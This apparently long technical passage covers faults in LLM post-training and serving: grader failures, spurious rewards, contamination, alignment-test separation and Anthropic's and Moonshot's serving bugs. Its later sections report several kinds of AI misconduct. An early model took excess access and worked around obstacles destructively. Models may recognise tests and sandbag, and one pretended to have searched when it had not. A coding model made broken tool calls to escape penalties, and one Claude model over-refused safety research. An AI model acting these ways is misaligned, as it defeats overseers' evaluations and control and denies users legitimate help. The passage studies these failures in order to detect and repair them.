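The same characters can correspond to different tokens. The generating engine might produce two closing brackets as two separate tokens. If the software stores the text but not the token IDs, the tokeniser may later encode both brackets as a single token. The trainer then adjusts the probability of a token that the policy never sampled, and the stored probabilities no longer match the tokens. An importance ratio cannot correct this, because the two programs are scoring different sequences.

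Li and colleagues recommend passing the original token IDs to the trainer, as Chang's team did for *Rufus-Air*. A check should compare the engine's token IDs with those the trainer receives, including the markers between turns, and stop the batch if any differ.

### Failed graders recorded as zero

A grader can time out or lose its connection. If the software records a reward of 0, the training algorithm treats the failure as a wrong answer. Suppose all eight answers to the median question are right, and the grader fails on two of them. GRPO gives the six graded answers an advantage of +0.58 and the other two −1.73, although the group should have produced no update.

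Time limits cause more grading failures for slow programs and long answers, so counting failures as wrong trains the model against such answers even when they are right. The software should record a failure as a missing grade and leave it out of the group's average. This removes the false penalty, but slow answers are still underrepresented, so developers should raise the time limit or retry if failures cluster among them.

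A log of failures by task, answer length and machine would show such clusters. Developers can also send the grader a known right answer every few minutes. If the grader returns a 0 or no grade, the problem is in the grader rather than the policy.

### Chips that silently compute wrong values

A faulty chip can return a wrong number without reporting an error. If the chip is generating rollouts, the log-probability check may catch the fault, because the trainer recomputes the log-probabilities of the same tokens on different hardware. Plotting the differences by machine would make one bad machine stand out.

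A fault in the trainer is harder to find. Large runs keep several copies of some weights, and comparing their checksums reveals a corrupted copy. But if a chip computes a bad gradient and the system averages it with the others before updating, every copy receives the same wrong update and the checksums still match. To catch this, developers can occasionally repeat a batch on other chips and compare the gradients. With ordinary kernels, harmless rounding differences could hide a small fault. Deterministic kernels with a fixed order of addition make the results repeatable on identical hardware, so any difference would point to a fault.

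## Random rewards that raised test scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained a maths model with rewards assigned by the equivalent of a coin toss, so the rewards carried no information about whether its answers were correct. Its score on a standard test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Someone who saw only the test scores could have mistaken the random rewards for fairly accurate grading.

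### Five rewards for one model

The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-trained member of the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on which the model scored 49.4% before training. The team trained it for 300 steps with GRPO and no KL penalty, and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1:

| Answer that earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
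|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| The model's most common answer, using only questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, as the prompt requested | 13.8 |

Random rewards also raised scores when the probability of giving a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%. At zero, scores didn't change, because GRPO needs differences between rewards to update the model. In other model families, Llama and OLMo, scores mostly stayed flat or got worse when the reward was random or wrong.

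GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so when a coin toss sets the rewards, every answer's advantage averages to zero over many tosses. Most of the rewarded answers may happen to be right, but then most of the penalised ones are too, so this can't explain why random rewards help. Something other than the reward must have determined the direction of training.

### Amplifying a habit

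Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened a habit the model already had. Before training, 65.0% of its answers contained Python code, followed by output it made up because it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. The Llama models wrote no code, and one OLMo model wrote it in 98% of its answers but did better without it.

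To test this, the team made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6. The team also trained models without ever rewarding answers that contained Python. This removed the gain from rewarding boxed answers, but not the gain on MATH-500 from rewarding wrong ones. Code therefore explains only part of the gains. If answers with and without code had kept their original accuracy, the increase in code use to 95.6% of answers would have raised the score to about 59%, which accounts for roughly half of the gain from random rewards.

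The team attributes the amplification to GRPO's clipping rule, which allows larger probability increases for common tokens than for rare ones. In their main comparison, the share of answers containing code rose only with clipping. However, runs without clipping were so erratic that some improved by chance.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes the role of clipping. When the same model was trained on random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved with clipping switched off and sometimes declined with it on. The paper also calculates that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction. That ratio is weaker evidence than the training runs because, under random rewards, the large part points in a different direction each time and tends to cancel, while a small bias in a constant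 direction adds up.

Their own explanation is that stronger models benefit more. A Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 went from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps of random rewards, whereas a smaller Qwen maths model gained much less. They define the damage from random rewards as the advantage that right answers should have received but didn't. If $n$ of $G$ answers are right, the average damage is

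$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

For 16 answers, the formula gives 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. But these numbers equal the whole signal that a perfect grader would have given, so on average random rewards destroy all of it in both cases. The formula can explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why they improve.

### Remembering the test

A third explanation is *contamination*, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first 60% of each problem. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right final answer in 53.6%. Llama-3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. It is hard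 to see how a model could complete the text of half the problems word for word without having been trained on them.

Wu and colleagues tested whether memorization also explained the gains by randomly generating new arithmetic problems, such as long chains of fractions, squares and cubes. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse. The team concluded that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

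This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the experiment supports. Besides being unseen, the new problems differed from MATH-500 because they were pure calculation with long decimal answers, and a habit that helps with word problems might not help there. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which it couldn't have done by remembering answers alone.

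*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that it says switch models from reasoning to recall. However, it treats every question that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which would include questions where the model only learned to present its answer properly.

### An understated starting score

A gain can also look large because the starting score was measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were substantially too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did with a suitable prompt and settings.

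Qwen2.5-Math-7B is especially sensitive to prompts. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up from Shao's team, reports that a prompt unrelated to maths raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. That is within 2 points of the gain from random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template lowered the model's score considerably, and that RL mostly restored the score it had without the template. Much of the apparent learning may therefore have been the model adapting to an awkward prompt.

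The gain from rewarding wrong answers is also harder to interpret because *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found that many supposedly wrong answer keys were right (see the section on automatic checkers).

### Gains on new problems

Random rewards can raise scores even when the test problems are new. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated new arithmetic word problems and trained saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model, from different points in its development. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards made much difference. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average to a starting score of 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. At the next checkpoint, shortly after the start of *mid-training*, a stage with more selective and task-focused data, random rewards added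 26.8 points on average to a starting score of 13.5%.

The effect was unreliable. Most of that average came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Only three of twelve checkpoints from mid-training gained more than 10 points on average, and one lost 11.8.

Mao and colleagues then trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training one on identical answers with identical random rewards:

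| Source of the answers | Mean gain, pretraining checkpoint | Mean gain, mid-training checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Mid-training checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Chen and colleagues' account depends on how many of the answers are right. That number was the same for both learners in each row, so it can't explain why one gained more.

In another experiment, the team replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a certain form. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems, although the training had included no solvable problems. When the team also removed the instruction, no run got above 23%. The instruction may have brought out a useful way of answering that some runs then reinforced by chance. Mao and colleagues accept that the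 model may have learned to produce right answers more reliably without learning any new mathematics. The 68.5% should also be read cautiously, because picking the best run requires the answer key, even though the training didn't use it.

*Checking the Checkers* considers the dispute open, since the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. The explanations are also compatible. For Qwen on MATH-500, leaked problems and a poor prompt probably account for much of the gain, because there is direct evidence of both. Leaked test problems can't explain the OLMo-2 results, though adaptation to the answer format might. Whatever the mechanism, the ability must have come from earlier training, because random rewards contain no information about which answers are right.

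### Controls that show what a reward added

Without a control, a rising score doesn't show that the reward contained any information. In Shao's experiment, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4, so correct grading accounted for 7.7 points, about a quarter of the gain. On the AIME 2024 competition, the gains were 15.3 points with correct rewards and 10.2 with random ones, a difference of about one and a half problems out of 30.

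The later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends runs with uninformative rewards as a standard control. A closely matched control shuffles the real rewards among the answers to each question, which keeps the number of rewards and the sizes of advantage in each group the same and removes only the link with correctness. One control run isn't enough, because if half of such runs improve, as in the OLMo-2 experiment, a single run has a 50% chance of missing the effect. The chance that five runs all miss it is 3%. Each of Shao's runs took about a day on eight graphics chips. For the largest models, developers would have to run the control on a smaller version, which may respond differently.

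Testing a method on several model families can show whether it works only because of one family's tendencies. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods that needed few or no correct answers. One rewarded agreement with the model's own majority answer, and the other trained on a single example. On Qwen models, both matched the results of training with correct rewards, but they mostly failed on other families.

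Test questions also need to be newer than all the training data, including the SFT examples. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models in Shao's study, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. New competitions supply few problems, and the thousands that a program can generate tend to be narrow. Wu's test with partial problems is useful for screening older questions, but a model might have seen a translation or paraphrase that it can't reproduce word for word.

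Finally, developers should test the untrained model with several reasonable prompts and compare its best result with the trained model's. This control takes far less compute than the others, and it might have prevented much of the confusion over Qwen.

### Keeping alignment tests separate from training

Alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, can become contaminated too. If training includes the test scenarios, a model can learn to behave well only in those. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes how it tries to prevent this.

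Anthropic uses *canary strings* for public test sets. These are unusual sequences of characters that a dataset's creators put in its files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training. Searching for the string misses copies that someone has retyped or posted without it. Anthropic also says it built no copies or near-copies of its alignment evaluations for training.

Repairs are harder to keep separate, because developers need to know what went wrong in order to fix it. Anthropic compares its approach to the usual three-way split in machine learning:

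| Data in machine learning | Purpose | Anthropic's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Teaches the model | Repair data from a third source, separate from both tests |
| Validation set | Helps developers choose between versions | A small, fixed test that recreates one problem |
| Test set | Measures the final result | Monitoring during training, alignment audits and monitoring of real use |

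The last row is the outer layer, and Anthropic doesn't train against it or use it to compare repairs. When the outer layer reveals a problem, staff build the small test, try repairs on it, and then check whether the problem still appears in the outer layer.

In one case, Claude refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance between existing safety datasets, which made the model refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. Anthropic corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests, so any drop in refusals of those requests couldn't come from memorised examples.

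Anthropic made a second repair after staff who used Mythos Preview early on found that it sometimes took more access than it should or worked around obstacles destructively. Anthropic added training environments that penalised such actions. These environments didn't imitate the settings where staff had seen the problem, and Anthropic developed them without checking them against any evaluation. They also gave no reward for finishing the task, since that reward could have taught the model to do the same things covertly.

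Anthropic avoids training against monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it lists two exceptions. One is the accidental exposure of reasoning to graders described earlier. The other is that filters used to select some of the SFT data from older models could read the reasoning.

### How repeated selection leaks information

A test can influence a model without any of its questions entering the training data. Suppose developers use a 100-question test to compare 20 repairs, each of which leaves the model with a true pass rate of 80%. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of 4 points, so if the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 87%. The developers choose that repair and report a gain of 7 points that wouldn't appear on a new test.

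This is why Anthropic doesn't rely on the small test as its final measurement. The outer layer can become less reliable in the same way, but more slowly, because repairing the problems it finds leaves behind those it can't detect, as with the training monitor described earlier. Anthropic warns that frequent changes guided by an evaluation can have an effect similar to training on it. It judges the risk low for Mythos Preview but gives no measurement, such as the difference between scores on tests that guided repairs and tests that nobody had used before. Developers could measure this difference by not using some audits until the release decision and replacing them afterwards.

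### When a model recognises a test

Even a test that has never influenced training can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations of a certain kind, but recognises 90% of the tests for this and behaves well in all of those. The measured rate will then be 0.5%. In 200 tests, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is 37%, compared with about 1 in 30,000 if the model recognised none of them. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 5%.

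Recognizing that it is being tested can also make a model look less capable than it is. In the secret side-task tests described earlier, Mythos Preview rarely succeeded undetected. But Anthropic thinks the model could probably tell that these were evaluations, so it can't rule out that the model underperformed on purpose. The usual remedy is to train the model on the task and see how well it can do. Here, that would mean rewarding the model for fooling a monitor that reads its reasoning, and Anthropic expects that this training would overstate the model's normal ability.

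Counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test isn't enough, because it may recognise a test without writing so, and suspecting one doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. Anthropic therefore also measured unspoken recognition in Mythos Preview's internal activations, and ran experiments that suppressed the internal representations of being tested. Comparing a model's behaviour with and without this suppression gives more direct evidence of whether recognising a test affects behaviour, provided the suppression changes nothing else.

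The most concerning behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview appeared during complex work inside Anthropic, not in the evaluation suite. The model may have recognised the tests, or the tests may have been too simple to provoke the behaviour. Monitoring of real use caught it, but only after the model had started working on the company's own systems.

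## A sound model served incorrectly: Anthropic's 2025 faults

Users can get worse answers than the developers measured even when nothing is wrong with the model's weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the company's serving software degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. One Claude model name covers many set-ups, because Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and offers it through its own developer API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

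| Fault | Began | Models | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | By 2 September |
| Most probable token dropped | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 4 to 12 September |

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

Anthropic had set up separate servers for a version of Sonnet 4 it was preparing, which could take in 1 million tokens at once. On 5 August, the routing software began mistakenly sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests to these servers, which gave worse answers. Anthropic doesn't explain why servers configured for long texts handled short ones badly.

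On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, sent more short requests to the wrong servers. The misrouted share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too, so some users got a long run of bad answers while others got none.

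The share was much lower on other platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing rule on 4 September, but the fix did not reach all of the company's own platform until 16 September, or Bedrock until 18 September.

### Corrupted output

The second fault was a wrong setting on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. An optimisation to speed up generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in that context, so an English answer could contain a Thai greeting, or a program could contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change and added a release test for unexpected characters, which would catch the Thai text but probably not a syntax error such as a misplaced bracket.

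### A most probable token that disappeared

Claude's serving software uses top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, usually up to a combined probability of 99% or 99.9%. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, where the model should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. Claude's probabilities are in BF16, the 16-bit format described earlier, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. As a simplified example, suppose one step records the highest probability as 0.4012 in 32 bits. The next step keeps any token with a probability of at least 0.4012, but it reads the probabilities in BF16, where 0.4012 becomes 0.4004. It therefore drops the most likely token.

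In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the sampling code to correct this and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in *approximate top-k*, a fast operation for finding the most probable tokens. The operation is supposed to make errors only among the least probable candidates, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

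Such an error does the most damage when the model is most confident. If a closing bracket has a probability of 90%, a comma 6% and a semicolon 4%, dropping the bracket from the candidates raises the comma's probability to 60%.

The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it on Haiku 3.5, then found user reports about Opus 3 that matched it. Engineers couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too. They also switched to an exact top-k operation, which had become fast enough to use.

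### What hid the faults

Each fault had different symptoms on different models and platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. The first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect the increase to an ordinary load-balancing change. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

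Anthropic's evaluations hadn't captured the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a syntax error can read the error message and fix the code, so it may still pass the test.

An average also dilutes a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points. Developers would need about 500,000 answers from before the fault and 500,000 from after it for that drop to reach twice its standard error. If they compared the two kinds of server directly, they would need about 40 answers from each to reach the same threshold.

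Anthropic also releases changes to small "canary" groups first. It doesn't report the results from those groups, but a small group provides even less data on a rare fault. A staged release of one change can also miss its interaction with another. The load-balancing change, for example, did harm only because the routing fault already existed.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a bug. Anthropic kept the rules and said it would build better tools for investigating the feedback users send.

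### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users complained again in March and April 2026, mostly about Claude Code. This time the API and the serving software were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes in the product around the model:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
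| Bug in deleting old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the weights here, but the company knew from its tests that the model showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. Most users kept the new default even after the setting became easier to see.

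Anthropic meant the second change to save users money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. When a user came back after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving the model with less and less record of its reasons. Anthropic did not catch the bug through code reviews, automated tests or staff use. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it from most internal users. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty code and the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

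The third change added a system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. Staff found the 3% drop only when they ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did.

### Finding the layer at fault

An answer depends on the weights, on the software that serves them, and on the instructions and settings that a product adds. Developers can locate a fault by changing one of these and holding the other two fixed:

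| Layer | What went wrong at Anthropic | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing in either episode | Run the old and new checkpoints with the same software and prompts |
| Serving software | Misrouting, corrupted output, lost tokens | Send identical tokens to production and to a trusted copy |
| Instructions and settings | Lower effort, deleted reasoning, word limits | Send saved requests straight to the API, changing one setting or line at a time |

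A model's name identifies only the weights. To reconstruct what a user received, developers also need the software version, the settings and the full prompt as the model read it.

### Running the evaluations on production

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, where a routing error can affect the result. When users complained about Codex that October, OpenAI also ran evaluations, testing each type of hardware. It found slightly worse results on some older machines and removed those machines, according to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025).

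The team also trained models to predict hourly user retention from details such as hardware and software version, and the results somewhat supported the finding. Retention was a poor guide in the GPT-4o release decision because flattery can raise it. It is more informative for comparing machines that run the same model, if each machine serves similar users.

The team compared the raw tokens produced by months of API versions to look for changes in the model's input. It found two extra line breaks around the description of the tools and judged them harmless. A more serious bug affected software that restricts which tokens the model may choose, and made the model switch languages mid-answer. It occurred in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team found no single large fault behind the complaints.

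A new feedback command linked each reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. Engineers can use such links to see whether complaints cluster on one kind of server before they read any conversations, which would have helped with Anthropic's misrouted requests.

### Comparing tokens with a reference

The comparison of probabilities that exposes training-inference mismatch also works on a released model. Sampling complicates it, because two correct copies can choose different tokens by chance. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of this randomness by giving both copies the same random seed. Common serving software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total:

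$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is the random number, which the seed determines. A trusted copy recomputes every $z_i$ and measures how far the token actually served, $s$, falls short of the best one:

$$\delta = \max_i z_i - z_s.$$

If both copies choose the same token, $\delta$ is zero. This happened for more than 98% of tokens when the model was served correctly. The method reliably detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers within 300 tokens, while detecting subtler compression took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

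Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug that picked 1% of tokens at random from the model's top 2 or top 32, regardless of their probabilities. On a small Llama model, the average of $\delta$ was enough to detect both versions. On a mixture-of-experts Qwen model, the average couldn't distinguish the top-2 version from harmless differences between chips, but a measure that gave more weight to rare, large deviations could.

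Anthropic's top-k bug was also intermittent and sometimes severe, so this kind of check should suit it. Attaching debugging tools to the live program could make the bug disappear, but this check avoids that because the trusted copy works on saved outputs.

Customers of a hosted model often can't obtain its probabilities or set its seed. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests the model without either. It sends the same prompt many times and compares each answer's frequency with its probability under a reference model. A second test has the hosted model write long passages and measures whether they are more or less probable under the reference than expected. This test keeps every run separate so that averaging doesn't hide a few very bad ones.

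Across seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models, both measures were at most weakly related to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of short science questions. But for versions whose worst runs deviated strongly, success on Terminal-Bench, a set of long command-line tasks, declined as the tasks exposed the agent to more of the model's output. Seven versions is a small sample, and long tasks can also fail because of time-outs or faulty tools.

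*Token Arena* (2026) compares hosts with the developer's own API on 1,024 fixed prompts. A fixed set makes results comparable over time, but Wu and colleagues point out that a dishonest host could recognise the prompts and send only those to a faithful copy of the model.

### Outside companies serving Kimi K2

Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and other companies serve them. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says users kept reporting odd benchmark scores. Wrong sampling settings caused many of these, but Moonshot also tested various hosts and found widespread differences from its own API.

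Its first public test focused on tool calls. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a host the same prompts that Moonshot used, then checks when the model calls a tool and the content of each call against the official results. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts reached only 61% to 72% similarity. These percentages summarise differences in counts such as valid and invalid calls, so they aren't shares of correct answers.

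An engineer who ran the test on the inference engine vLLM found out how far formatting alone can lower the result. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives these figures for about 4,000 requests:

| Set-up | Tool calls | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| vLLM at first | 248 | 218 |
| vLLM after the repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 |

The main fault was that the end of the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Moonshot's chat template needed a particular option to add this marker, but vLLM discarded that option for security reasons. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, which the template printed into the prompt, and its tool-call parser rejected some usable calls because their labels had a slightly different format.

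Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API prevents these by blocking the tokens that would name such a tool. The API's perfect score therefore measures the whole service, including a safeguard that doesn't come with the weights.

Moonshot has since expanded the test to six parts. One uses long answers to competition problems, which can expose compression and memory faults that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before users do.

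### Replaying recent conversations

Developers can also test a new model by having it answer past user requests. Unlike an A/B test, this exposes no users to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes such a test, run before the model's release. OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to each. Another model then labelled the replies. OpenAI estimated that about 47 in 100,000 would break its harassment policy, compared with 56 for GPT-5.2. For violent wrongdoing, the estimate rose from about 20 to 23.

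*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. It compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, on 13 cases where the rate of some disallowed content later changed by at least half. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts predicted it in 7. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same, largely because many rates barely changed.

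Replay also gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. A detector classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations.

The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in production was 35.2. To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in production, any remaining gap in the results had to come from the surrounding software and tools. Differences in that software and those tools explained most of the largest errors, and without them no estimate would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

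Replaying a released model on its own conversations can therefore also test the serving system, but it can't rule out rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million.

### When users rate a faulty answer

A serving fault could also reach the next model through user feedback. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 5% of the normal answers they rate and 25% of the faulty ones. If 16% of answers are faulty, as in Anthropic's worst hour, the faulty ones account for

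$$\frac{0.16 \times 25\%}{0.16 \times 25\% + 0.84 \times 5\%} \approx 49\%$$

of all the thumbs-downs. A reward model trained on them sees the text but not the server. It could learn something harmless from stray Thai in an English answer. If the misrouted answers were only slightly worse and mostly about programming, it might instead learn to mark down features common to programming answers.

The Claude Code bug could have left an even more misleading record. If the software stored the complete conversation, including the reasoning it had withheld from the model, the model would seem to have ignored its own earlier reasoning.

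A serving fault could reach training, but none of the published accounts discussed here documents a case. Anthropic encourages users to send thumbs-down reports, but neither of its postmortems mentions training on them.

Storing the server, software version and exact prompt with each rating would let developers remove the affected feedback later, but they need to remove it in a way the model can't learn to exploit. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* reports that the company, which trains its coding model Composer on live use, originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. The model learned to make broken calls deliberately, presumably because a discarded example couldn't lower its reward. Removing answers according to the server that produced them avoids this incentive, because the model can't control where it runs.

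## How faults at several stages combine, and how to test the whole pipeline

Faults in a pipeline can combine in four ways. They can weaken the signal one after another, push it in the same direction, hide one another, or return in the next model's training data. The last would happen if users' ratings of misrouted answers became training data, which would turn a serving fault into a labelling fault.

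### A signal that weakens at every stage

Suppose four stages lie between an answer's true quality and the reward that the optimiser receives: a person's judgement, the stored record, the reward model, and the software that delivers its score. Each stage passes on a score that has a correlation of 0.9 with the score it received. In the simplest model, every score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and

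$$s_k = 0.9\,s_{k-1} + \sqrt{1-0.9^2}\;\varepsilon_k.$$

Here $s_0$ is the true quality, and each $\varepsilon_k$ is a Gaussian (bell-curve) error, independent of everything before it. The correlation between true quality and the final reward is then $0.9^4$, or about 0.66.

With a correlation of $c$, the scores rank two random answers correctly with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(c)/\pi$, which is 86% after one stage and 73% after four. Repairing one stage completely raises the final correlation only to 0.73, so a team could fix a real fault, see little improvement and wrongly conclude that the fault didn't matter.

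The calculation does not hold when errors at different stages are related, as they often are. The final correlation can be lower than the product if annotators favour long answers and the reward model exaggerates that preference, or higher if a later stage corrects an earlier error. Training can also lower the correlation, because as the policy improves, its answers may become more alike in quality while the errors stay the same size. If the spread of true quality halves, the correlation falls from 0.66 to 0.40.

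Large errors may also be more common than a Gaussian distribution allows. With Gaussian errors, a very high score still indicates high quality, but with heavier tails the highest scores may come mostly from errors. In *The post-training instrument cluster* (2025), a practitioner's guide to monitoring RL, von Csefalvay warns that a KL penalty alone may not prevent reward hacking when errors are heavy-tailed.

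### Faults that add up and faults that hide each other

Four independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, combine to a standard deviation of 0.2, while four biases of 0.1 in the same direction add up to 0.4.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports two bugs in widely used training software that both made SFT worse without an error message. One was in DeepSpeed, a library for training on many chips. Training software often splits a batch into parts, adds up their gradients and then updates the weights once. When the optimiser ran on the computer's main processor to save memory, DeepSpeed passed on only the first part's gradient, so with eight equal parts, seven eighths of the data would have had no effect. If researchers use such a weakened SFT run as a baseline, competing methods look better than they are.

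Faults can also hide each other. In OpenAI's 2019 experiment, the flipped sign on the penalty kept the text fluent, which made the flipped reward harder to notice. Anthropic's December 2024 workaround hid a second bug in its token selection, and removing the workaround exposed users to that bug. A correct repair can therefore lower a score. Developers who suspect two faults can test the pipeline with neither repaired, with each repaired alone, and with both repaired. Ten suspected faults give 1,024 combinations but only 45 pairs, so testing pairs is far more practical.

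### A trait that returns in the next model's data

OpenAI's goblins could spread when the company reused rollouts as training examples. How fast such a loop works depends on the reward and on $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty. If answers with a trait earn an extra reward $d$ and otherwise score like the rest, the earlier formula for the best possible policy implies that training multiplies the trait's odds by $e^{d/\beta}$. When each generation starts from the last and uses it as the reference model, the odds after $n$ generations are

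$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \; e^{nd/\beta}.$$

With an extra reward of 0.07 and $\beta = 0.1$, $d/\beta$ is 0.7 and the odds roughly double each time:

| Generation | Share of answers with the trait |
|---|---|
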